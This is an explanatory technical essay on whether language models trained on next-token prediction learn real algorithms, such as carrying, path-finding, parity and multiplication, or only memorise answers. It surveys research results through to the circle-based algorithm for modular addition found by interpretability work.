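For addition, we can calculate how much storage an algorithm saves over a lookup table. There are 1,000,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A lookup table needs an entry for each pair, at about 11 bits per sum, or 11 million bits. The method taught in school needs only 200 facts, which give the digit to write and whether to carry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, with and without a carried 1. These facts fit into about 1,000 bits, plus the storage needed for instructions to apply them in the right order.

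The answers run from 0 to 1,998. If each answer is one token, and a network assigns equal probability to every sum it can't rule out, then learning part of the method gets it part of the reward, because it can rule out more sums.

| What the network adds correctly | Sums it can't rule out | Loss per answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,999 | 7.60 |
| The hundreds | 199 | 5.29 |
| The hundreds and tens | 19 | 2.94 |
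| All three columns | 1 | 0 |

If one token in 100,000 is an answer of this kind, perfect addition lowers the average loss by 7.6 / 100,000, or 0.000076 nats. A network could gain as much by raising its probability for one common word from 0.50 to 0.54, if that word makes up a thousandth of the text. The reward for addition is small, and addition competes with everything else the weights could store.

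Wei describes the overall loss as a weighted average over a huge number of tasks, each with a tiny weight. He suggests that a model with a loss of 4 may already have nearly perfect grammar, in which case more of the drop from 4 to 3 would come from tasks such as mathematics. If so, rare skills contribute more to reducing the loss once the model has made the easy gains.

These sums can add very little to the average loss and still appear many times in training. A training run of ten trillion tokens would include 100 million of them, enough to cover every pair 100 times, and each wrong answer produces its full loss on its own token. With that much practice, the model could learn to carry digits, or it could memorize a very large table of answers.

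### A theorem about longer passages

The loss scores one token at a time. Cao and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on it still can't write passages that look right word by word but are incoherent as a whole. Their theorem is about recurrent networks (networks with loops), not transformers.

It relies on a distinguisher, a test that receives a stretch of real text plus the next *k* tokens and returns 0 or 1. For example, it might return 1 if those tokens contain a false sum. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 when the model wrote the *k* tokens and how often it returns 1 when they come from the real document, averaged over all positions in the text. The model is "indistinguishable" from its training data if every test that a recurrent network of limited size and running time could run has an advantage of at most ε, a small number.

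The proof shows how to use any successful test to build a better model. If a test has advantage α, a somewhat larger network could contain both the model and the test, and make the continuations that the test flags less probable. Cao and Vempala show that this would lower the loss by at least α²/(4*k*) nats per token, or 0.00025 nats for a test of ten tokens (*k* = 10) with an advantage of 0.1. Suppose that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, and that the next size up lowers the loss by less than this amount. Then no such test can exist, because the larger network could have used it. This holds even if nobody knows the test or trains against it. Because the loss can't keep falling by that much forever, a size picked at random from a suitable range will, with a probability of at least 0.9, be one where the next size up improves the loss by less than this amount.

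The result depends mostly on the assumption that training finds the lowest loss. Cao and Vempala don't prove that gradient descent does this, or work out how much text it would need. The network's size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/ε and the size of the tests, but its running time can grow exponentially. Factoring suggests that this is unavoidable for some texts, because a small test can check proposed factors by multiplying them, whereas the model has to find them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run for that long on one token.

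The theorem guarantees little about rare skills. Cao and Vempala illustrate the theorem with training data made up of mathematical derivations, where a test for mistakes would have a large advantage over a model that makes them. But in text with one sum per 100,000 tokens, only about one in 10,000 ten-token windows contains the answer to a sum, so the test would have an advantage of just 0.0001 over a model that got every sum wrong. Ruling out such a model requires an ε below 0.0001. The bound on the network's size grows with 1/ε⁴, which is already 10¹⁶ when ε is 0.0001.

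### Computing what the next token doesn't need

In "27 + 15 = 42", the token after "15" is "=", which a network can predict without adding anything. Starting the addition at that point could still help with the "42". Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask how training produces features (quantities that a network's internal state represents) at positions where the next token doesn't depend on them. They split the slope that gradient descent follows into three parts, which add up exactly to the whole:

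- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching: later positions retrieve the feature through attention, so the loss on later tokens also adjusts the weights that compute it. Adding 27 and 15 before the "=" would be an example.
- Circuit sharing: a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it isn't.

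To test the effect of pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues trained networks in which the loss on one token couldn't adjust the calculations at earlier positions. To remove circuit sharing, they used separate weights for the first and second parts of the sequence. In one toy task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed an "A" in the first. A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking every token that comes after an "A" and finding the most common marked token. The marks don't help it predict anything in the random half. Without pre-caching, the networks failed to learn the task, whether or not the two parts shared weights.

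They also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the contents of squares that don't affect the next legal moves from its internal states, though the model represented these squares less well than the ones that do. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a measurable effect on how the model represented these less relevant squares, but direct learning did not.

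In the most striking result, small language models trained on children's stories without pre-caching ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. This difference of 0.76 nats means that the models without pre-caching typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability as the ordinary models did. Rofin and colleagues could read grammatical features such as parts of speech from both sets of models about equally well, so a lack of simple syntax doesn't explain the higher loss.

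Pre-caching is easy to confuse with planning. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues measured how much removing a feature changed the predictions for later tokens, relative to the prediction for the next token. Features at both extremes of this ratio tended to concern code and other formal text. The features with the largest effects on later tokens contributed less than others when a simple added layer was used to predict several tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the ability to predict ahead arises because neighbouring tokens need similar information, an explanation that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024.

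### The path-finding task

The main objection to the argument from data is that a network can lower its loss with a shortcut and never get as far as the algorithm. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task where this happens. The network receives a shuffled list of arrows between numbered points. The arrows form several separate paths out of one central point. The network also receives the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. For example:

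- arrows: 9→6, 5→8, 3→1, 2→9, 8→3, 5→2
- start 5, goal 6
- answer: 5, 2, 9, 6

The task is easy to solve by working backwards. The only arrow into 6 comes from 9, the only arrow into 9 comes from 2, and the start leads to 2.

During training, however, the network predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in its input, which is called teacher forcing. After "5, 2", it can find the 9 by looking up the only arrow that leaves 2, and then the 6 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every token except the 2, because two arrows leave the start.

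Once the network has learned the cheat, the loss on the easy tokens is close to zero and they no longer help it learn. It then has to learn to predict the one hard token without help from the others, which requires a chain of backward lookups. A single wrong lookup spoils the result, so getting four of five steps right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 possible combinations, and the loss wouldn't show which ones were close.

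Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a non-transformer network called Mamba on 200,000 examples until the networks fitted all of them. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of paths, which is no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

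Two changes helped. The first was to make networks write the route from goal to start, which they learned to do because each step is then a single lookup. The second was to replace the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder, so that networks could no longer use those tokens to cheat. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs networks solved the task, learning the later points of the route before the earlier ones.

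The objective rewards backward lookup, although the networks failed to learn it. With five paths, using the cheat and guessing the first step at random gives a loss of 1.61 nats on every new graph, while backward lookup would reduce it to zero. The networks in this experiment could also bring their training loss to zero by memorising 200,000 first steps. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) prevented this by generating new graphs throughout training. The networks still failed, even on graphs with only nine points, so gradient descent didn't find the procedure that the objective rewarded.

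Frydenlund then made the task learnable with small changes, most of which kept teacher forcing and next-token prediction. One change was to name a random point on the route as the goal, instead of always naming the end. The cheat still works on this version, but some goals are now one step from the start, some two, and so on, so the network can learn backward lookup in stages. Training on paths of different lengths and hiding some of the answer tokens also helped. Frydenlund calls the original claim against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", and attributes the difficulty to the lack of easier subtasks. But all of these methods stopped working as the graphs grew.

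Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the objective in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using a path-finding task with two paths of five points. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they supplied. When they also trained the network to predict one further token, accuracy reached 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. They show that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the point before it. On puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10 per cent with next-token training to 87 per cent when the network learned to predict seven tokens at once.

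Training a network to predict several tokens at once isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on five paths of five points, and only a network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a fix that keeps the same objective but inserts later points of the route into the training examples as subgoals.

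It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem arises with novels, where a model never learns to plan the backstory in advance because the resolution is easy to predict once the backstory is on the page. They didn't test this, and Frydenlund doubts it. When Huang and colleagues replaced the simple paths with ones that branch at every point, the cheat no longer worked, and next-token training did improve with more data. Ordinary text also contains problems of many lengths, often with intermediate steps written out, which is much closer to the conditions under which Frydenlund's networks learned the task.

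## Whether gradient descent can find the algorithm

In Frydenlund's path-finding experiments, the objective rewarded backward lookup, but the networks didn't learn it. Even if a network can compute a function (expressivity) and doing so would lower the loss, training may not find the right weights with a feasible amount of data and computation (learnability). A designer can write down the threshold network for the parity of 20 bits in a minute because they know what each unit is for, whereas gradient descent has only the slope of the loss at the current weights to work from.

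### Worst cases

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two threshold units that read the inputs and a third that computes the AND of their outputs. Given a list of inputs with the correct outputs, the task is to decide whether any weights get the whole list right. They proved that a method that always did this quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. But the difficulty comes partly from the network being so small. With an extra unit for each example, a network can memorise the list, and the weights are easy to find.

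Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant closed this loophole in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) by letting the learner use any network or program. Their argument relies on public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce unlimited training examples by encrypting random messages and pairing each result with one bit of the original. A small, shallow circuit of threshold units can compute that bit from the encrypted number and some of its powers if the secret key is built into the circuit. A method that could learn every such circuit from examples would break the encryption, even if its predictions were only slightly better than coin flips.

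If encryption is secure, no training method can learn, from inputs and outputs alone, every function that small networks can compute. This theorem leaves open whether addition is learnable, because encryption, unlike addition, is designed to hide its pattern.

### Which bits matter?

Parity is a simpler hard case. Suppose each training input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label is the parity of three of them, say the 4th, 17th and 31st. The learner doesn't know which three. If it guesses the 4th, 17th and 30th, it has two of the three right, but its predictions match the labels exactly half the time, the same as if it had none right.

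In principle, 20 examples are probably enough to identify the correct set of three bits, because there are 19,600 possible sets and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. If all the labels are correct, school algebra finds the set quickly, because each example is a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. If a few labels are wrong, this method fails, and the number of steps any known method takes grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of *k*, where *n* is the number of bits and *k* is the number that matter.

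Gradient descent averages over examples, and this obscures which bits matter. If we write the label *y* as +1 or −1, the slope of the loss for any weight has two parts. One is the same whichever bits matter. The other is the average of *y* × *g*(*x*), which measures how strongly the label correlates with *g*, a function that depends on the network and its current weights but not on the labels.

Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so no single *g* can correlate with many of them. If *g* stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. For 100 bits, the typical correlation is therefore at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. It would take roughly 10³⁰ examples to distinguish such a small correlation from chance, so in practice the slope is the same whichever bits matter.

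The prospects improve if only a few bits matter. With three bits out of 50, the same total is spread over 19,600 parities, so a typical correlation can be as large as 0.007, which can be detected with tens of thousands of examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary training succeeds in such cases. The experiments used 15 kinds of network and strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. For every combination, there was at least one of four step sizes at which a fifth or more of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

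The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs finished early, as some would have if the search depended on luck. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on the random choice of examples. Barak and colleagues explain the delay with a calculation that works for a case as small as five bits.

In this example, the bits are also written as +1 or −1, and the label *y* is the product of the first two. A single unit adds up all five bits with weights of 1 and turns negative totals into zero. With the loss −*y* × output, the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for each of the two relevant weights and +0.0625 for each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others from the first step, even though this unit alone can never compute the parity.

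The signal weakens quickly as the problem grows. For 101 bits, the slope on a relevant weight has a magnitude of 0.04 if two bits matter but only 0.0004 if four do, and separating the smaller slope from noise takes several million examples. A flat loss curve is poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed mathematically, the error rate stays at 49 per cent or more for nearly all of training while the relevant weights slowly grow.

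The theorem for more standard networks requires special starting weights and very large batches of examples, but the experiments also worked with ordinary random starting weights and one example at a time. On longer strings, the training time grew faster than the simple formula predicts. Random bits are an unusually hard test because no part of the answer is useful without the rest. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as writing programs contain a similar problem.

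### A network built to run another learning method

A theorem about stochastic gradient descent seems to contradict this. For any efficient method of learning from examples, gradient descent can train some network of reasonable size to learn whatever that method learns. This includes parities of hundreds of bits, because the algebraic method learns them efficiently from clean labels.

The proof builds the other learning method into the network. An efficient method reads an example, updates its memory and eventually makes predictions, and a circuit of reasonable size can do all of this. The designer translates the circuit into a network and keeps training from changing it by using units whose output is flat over some range. A unit in its flat range has a slope of zero, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights. A few other weights serve as memory, each storing one bit in its sign. When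 the network gives a wrong answer, the circuit can let the gradient reach one of these weights, and the step size is chosen so that the next update multiplies that weight by exactly −1, which flips the bit.

The argument about averages doesn't apply to this network because it trains on one example at a time. Each example contains a full equation about the hidden bits, and the circuit stores that equation before averaging over examples can remove it. The theorem assumes that someone has designed the units, wiring, starting weights and step size for this purpose, which effectively means writing the learning algorithm in advance. The theorem rules out the claim that gradient descent can never learn hard functions, but it gives no reason to expect a transformer with random starting weights to learn them.

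### Training data that show the steps

Changing the data is a more realistic way around the difficulty. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if the training text contains the intermediate steps. The predictor has no hidden layers. It scores each possible token by adding up weighted inputs, and picks the token with the highest score.

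A predictor like this can't compute XOR in one token, for the same reason that a single threshold unit can't, but it can in two. It first writes *a*, the AND of the inputs, which is 1 if *x* + *y* − 1.5 is above zero and 0 otherwise. It then writes the XOR, which is 1 if *x* + *y* − 2*a* − 0.5 is above zero and 0 otherwise. Choosing a definite token acts like a threshold, and the next step can use the result.

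The steps also make the task easier to learn. In the example with 50 bits, suppose the text shows the running parity of the bits that matter. The first token is then a copy of the 4th bit, so it correlates perfectly with that bit, while the correlation was nearly undetectable in the final answer. Teacher forcing, which caused the trouble in the path-finding task, helps here because the model predicts each token separately, given the correct earlier steps, and each prediction is easy. If a calculation has 100 steps and each learned rule fails on one input in 10,000, the whole chain fails on at most one input in 100.

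Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked examples, and it did about as well as Goat, a transformer with seven billion weights. He concludes that much of language models' power comes from training on text that shows its steps, and less from the architecture. The theorem supports this only for suitable data. Its linear predictor has separate weights for every position in the text, and the number of steps in the examples can be very large. Most importantly, someone has to know the algorithm well enough to write the steps down, so the theorem doesn't show that the predictor could have discovered the algorithm.

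Some human text shows the intermediate steps that lead to an answer, but much of it gives only the answer. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues study such a mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). In their main task, a transformer has to predict the parity of a string of bits, and only a small share of the training examples include the intermediate steps. With next-token prediction alone, the transformer needs an extreme amount of data or computation to learn the task, but it can learn it when next-token prediction is followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

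A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that after the first stage, the model writes out its steps in 1 answer out of 100 and is always right when it does. In the other 99 it guesses and is right half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct answers and teaches the model to produce more like them, the odds of writing out the steps double every round, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues prove for linear predictors that the recipe succeeds unless the share of worked examples is exponentially small in the number of bits. They saw the same pattern when they trained Llama language models on mathematics problems. In the parity task, reinforcement learning makes the model use a procedure more often that it already uses occasionally. This would not work if the model never wrote a correct chain of steps.

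### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication is a more familiar algorithm that gradient descent can fail to find. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, for example, the fourth digit from the right depends on the four products of digits that belong in that column (8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5), which add up to 48. Adding the 1 carried from the previous column gives a running sum of 49, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 4.

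In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. The model got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the complete answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model did no better.

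The same small transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers changed only the training examples. At first, each example included the partial products and running totals. In each later pass through the data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens of this working, until only the question and answer remained and the network had to do the working internally. A network of this size can therefore have weights that produce the answer in a single forward pass, but ordinary training fails to find them.

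Bai and colleagues then looked inside the successful network. Its first layer fetches pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the information used for each column. The researchers could read the running sum from this network's internal states much more accurately than from those of the failed network. The successful network also represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits at one end and odd digits at the other.

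They used this finding to fix ordinary training by adding a loss that trained the network to represent the running sum in each column. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent without any worked examples. This is good evidence that the missing running sum caused the failure, though the fix requires knowing the algorithm beforehand.

Computing the middle digits resembles the parity problem. A network that leaves out one product gets the digit right only if that product ends in 0, which about a quarter of them do, so training rewards a nearly correct method very little. But the failure isn't inevitable. Bai and colleagues trained on only about a thousandth of all pairs of four-digit numbers, and they mention an earlier model from another group, with two billion weights, that reached 95 per cent.

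*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is written down. In a single line of text, digits that must be combined are far apart. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid instead, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network that repeats one local operation needs just 321 weights. The researcher first worked out the structure of multiplication, then chose a layout and a network to match. This supports the view that the algorithm is simple, and that the data format and the architecture determine whether training can find it. General language models, however, receive arithmetic problems as lines of text.

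### Training logic gates directly

Gradient descent can also train networks of actual logic gates. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions from two bits to one bit.

Each function has a version that accepts any numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. These formulas give the usual answers when the inputs are 0 or 1, and their outputs change smoothly in between. A gate's output is the weighted average of the 16 functions' results, and training adjusts the weights.

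Suppose a gate is half AND and half OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the gate outputs 0.5. If a higher output would lower the loss, gradient descent shifts weight from AND to OR. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary Boolean circuit. The connections between gates are chosen at random and stay fixed throughout.

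Petersen's first networks could classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. The starting weights mattered a great deal. Each of the 16 functions has an opposite among the other 15, so a gate that mixes all of them equally outputs 0.5 for every input and passes no information to the next layer. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen and colleagues started the gates close to the function that passes on its first input, which made deeper circuits trainable. A network with 61 million gates correctly classified 86.29 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object.

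In 2025, Pietro Miotti and colleagues at Google used the method to learn the rule of the Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. They trained the circuit on all 512 possible combinations of these nine states, so it never had to handle a new combination, though it then ran correctly on larger grids.

Once trained, these networks are literally logic circuits, which answers one objection to premise 3 by showing that gradient descent can find working circuits that nobody designed. But knowing that each gate is a named logical operation isn't enough to work out what procedure 61 million of them carry out together. The method also doesn't make hard functions easier to learn. During training, the gates are graded units and the updates follow averaged gradients, so hidden parities are as hard for these networks to learn as for any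 other network.

### Why not just a table?

Even when gradient descent lowers the training loss to zero, it may have found only a lookup table. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs whose labels had all been replaced with random ones. The networks still learned to reproduce every label, though they did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new photographs. They had enough capacity to memorise the data in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain why they learned something more general from the true labels.

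One proposed reason is a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to settle on simpler solutions among those that fit the data. Part of this bias may exist before training starts. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied a small network with seven input bits. When they set its weights at random, some functions came up repeatedly, and these had short descriptions, such as giving the same output for nearly every input. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, so repeats would almost never occur if all were equally likely. More settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complicated one, so training that starts from random weights has more ways to end at a simple one.

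Engineers can add to this bias with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. In small networks trained on addition around a clock face, weight decay helps to explain why a general method eventually replaces memorised answers.

The amount of data also matters. A table of ten-digit sums would be impossibly large, so a network that sees new sums throughout training can't rely on one. Learning to carry directly lowers its loss on each new batch. A preference for simplicity is needed mainly where a table would fit, as in the experiment with photographs.

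If training prefers simple functions, "simple" can't just mean having the shortest program that fits the data. Gradient descent can hardly detect the parity of 100 bits among all the other functions, even though a program for it takes one line and is slightly shorter than one for long multiplication.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out a precise, idealized form of the preference for short programs. Solomonoff induction assigns a weight of 2^(−*L*) to every program that some fixed general-purpose computer could run, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. To predict how a sequence continues, one discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

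Suppose the data are 01010101 and so on. A program that repeats "01" might take 10 bits, while one that stores the digits seen so far and then prints zeros might take 25. Both fit the data, but the first has 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times the weight of the second, so we predict that the pattern will continue.

If another predictor can be written as a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff induction's total loss will exceed that predictor's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. But nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Even versions that limit running time take exponentially long.

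Many researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability suspect that deep learning does something similar by other means, searching for simple programs that explain the data. They use "program" to mean a solution composed of small operations that each depend on only a few values. This would explain the experiment with random labels. On this view, training finds a fairly short program that can tell cats from dogs, but falls back on a lookup table for random labels because no short program produces them. The hypothesis also fits the finding that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, as they would if they had found similar programs.

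An obvious objection is that most of what researchers see inside trained networks is messy. Supporters reply with an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran early video games. They recorded from its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but could not work out how the chip functions, although it certainly runs programs. The experiment is a fair reason to doubt the methods, but the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because messy results no longer count against it.

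Supporters concede two larger gaps. One is that nobody has defined what a program is in a network of continuous weights. Suppose one network runs a program and another runs the same program with an extra subroutine. If the first network's weights are gradually changed to match the second's, its behaviour also changes gradually, and no point stands out as the one where the subroutine appeared. A possible clue is that some units never respond to any input. A large network with such units behaves exactly like a smaller one, so a network's effective size can change as its weights do.

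It is also unclear why a local search should succeed. There are 2¹⁰⁰ bit strings of length 100, far too many to try one by one, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. Supporters conjecture that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complicated ones, so that training can build a complex program in stages. This agrees with the experiments on path-finding and multiplication, where networks learned the full procedure once the examples included shorter versions of the task or its intermediate steps. It also agrees with the failure to learn parities of many bits, which have no useful intermediate stages. So far, though, this is an interpretation of known results, and it can't be used to predict which tasks have such paths.

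### What the loss formula contains

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that next-token training contains no preference for short programs. The loss −ln *p* rewards only a match with the training data, and no term in it lists possible programs or gives a program of length *L* the weight 2^(−*L*). More computing power can bring a network closer to the minimum of this loss, but doesn't change where the minimum is. Engineers can change the target by selecting training text with more orderly examples, but Zenil et al. think the credit should then go to the selection rather than the loss.

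Zenil and colleagues direct this criticism mainly at a claim by Wan and Mei that minimising a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei convert a trained model into a family of programs, which get shorter as the model's loss falls. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that these are only some of the programs that Solomonoff induction includes. An increase in their combined weight doesn't show that all the others are negligible.

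They also report measurements of 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicting streams of digits produced by small programs. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. Any mixture of predictors that gives this method a tenth of its weight can fall at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

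This is evidence against treating these models as ready-made Solomonoff predictors, though the benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the simple method, as would be expected of a mixture that gave that method a weight between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Models trained on human text also reasonably assign some probability to the next symbol not being a digit, which accounts for some of the gap.

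The objection conflicts with the program-search hypothesis only if someone claims that minimising −ln *p* is by itself a search for short programs. The objection is right to reject that claim, since a table and a carrying procedure can have the same loss. Zenil and colleagues are writing about the loss formula, and they say explicitly that a network trained on it might still learn algorithms or even an approximate form of Solomonoff induction. The hypothesis is about the whole training process, including the architecture, the starting weights and gradient descent. Any of these could produce a preference for simple solutions. The small network with seven input bits, for example, favoured simple functions before it had seen any data.

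## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

The loss formula doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns, so finding out requires looking inside the trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work out the algorithm from the network's weights and internal activity. They have made the most progress with very small networks that do arithmetic or logic.

### What counts as evidence

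A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm needs at least three kinds of support:

- **The weights match.** Each variable of the algorithm appears somewhere in the network, and the weights in between carry out the steps.
- **Removing a part breaks the predicted behaviour.** Deleting something the algorithm needs causes the errors one would expect, while deleting other things does little harm.
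- **It holds on unseen inputs.** The algorithm also predicts the network's answers to questions that were absent from training.

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone to show which algorithm a network uses. A striking pattern in the weights may have no effect on the answers. Almost any damage makes a network perform worse, so a removal test is weak evidence unless researchers first use the proposed algorithm to predict which parts matter. Correct answers to new questions are usually consistent with several algorithms.

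### Adding around a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. It also never received the rules of addition or a definition of the modulus, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

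The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it "grokking".

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats addition as rotation. In a simplified example with a modulus of 7, 4 + 5 is 9, which wraps round to 2. The numbers 0 to 6 lie around a circle, a seventh of a turn apart, and the network stores each number as its coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. For 4 these are −0.90 and −0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97.

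School trigonometry turns these into the coordinates of the sum. If α is the angle for 4 and β the angle for 5, then:

- cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97) = −0.22
- sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.97

Nine steps around the circle are one full turn plus two steps, so these are also the coordinates of 2. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7), which is 1 if *c* is in the same place as the sum and lower otherwise. Computing this score takes only a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with fixed weights for each candidate.

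On this circle the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Because this lead is small, the network uses several circles at once. On circle *k*, consecutive numbers are *k* sevenths of a turn apart, and the score is cos(2π*k*(9 − *c*)/7).

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
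| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Only the right answer scores well on every circle, although a wrong answer can score well on one. Using several circles matters much more with a modulus of 113, because the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 on the first circle. There are 56 different circles, and the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

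### The removal tests

The algorithm closely matches the network's weights. The final step of the network turns the activity of 512 units into 113 scores. This step could use many independent patterns, but it consists almost entirely of ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 units respond mainly to a single circle.

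They then deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of *k*) from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise left over from training. When they instead removed the ten patterns and kept everything else, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

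This is unusually good evidence because the few components the network needed could be predicted from the algorithm, and the test results matched the prediction. However, the evidence comes from a network with only one layer that performs a single task.

### Why the network stopped memorising

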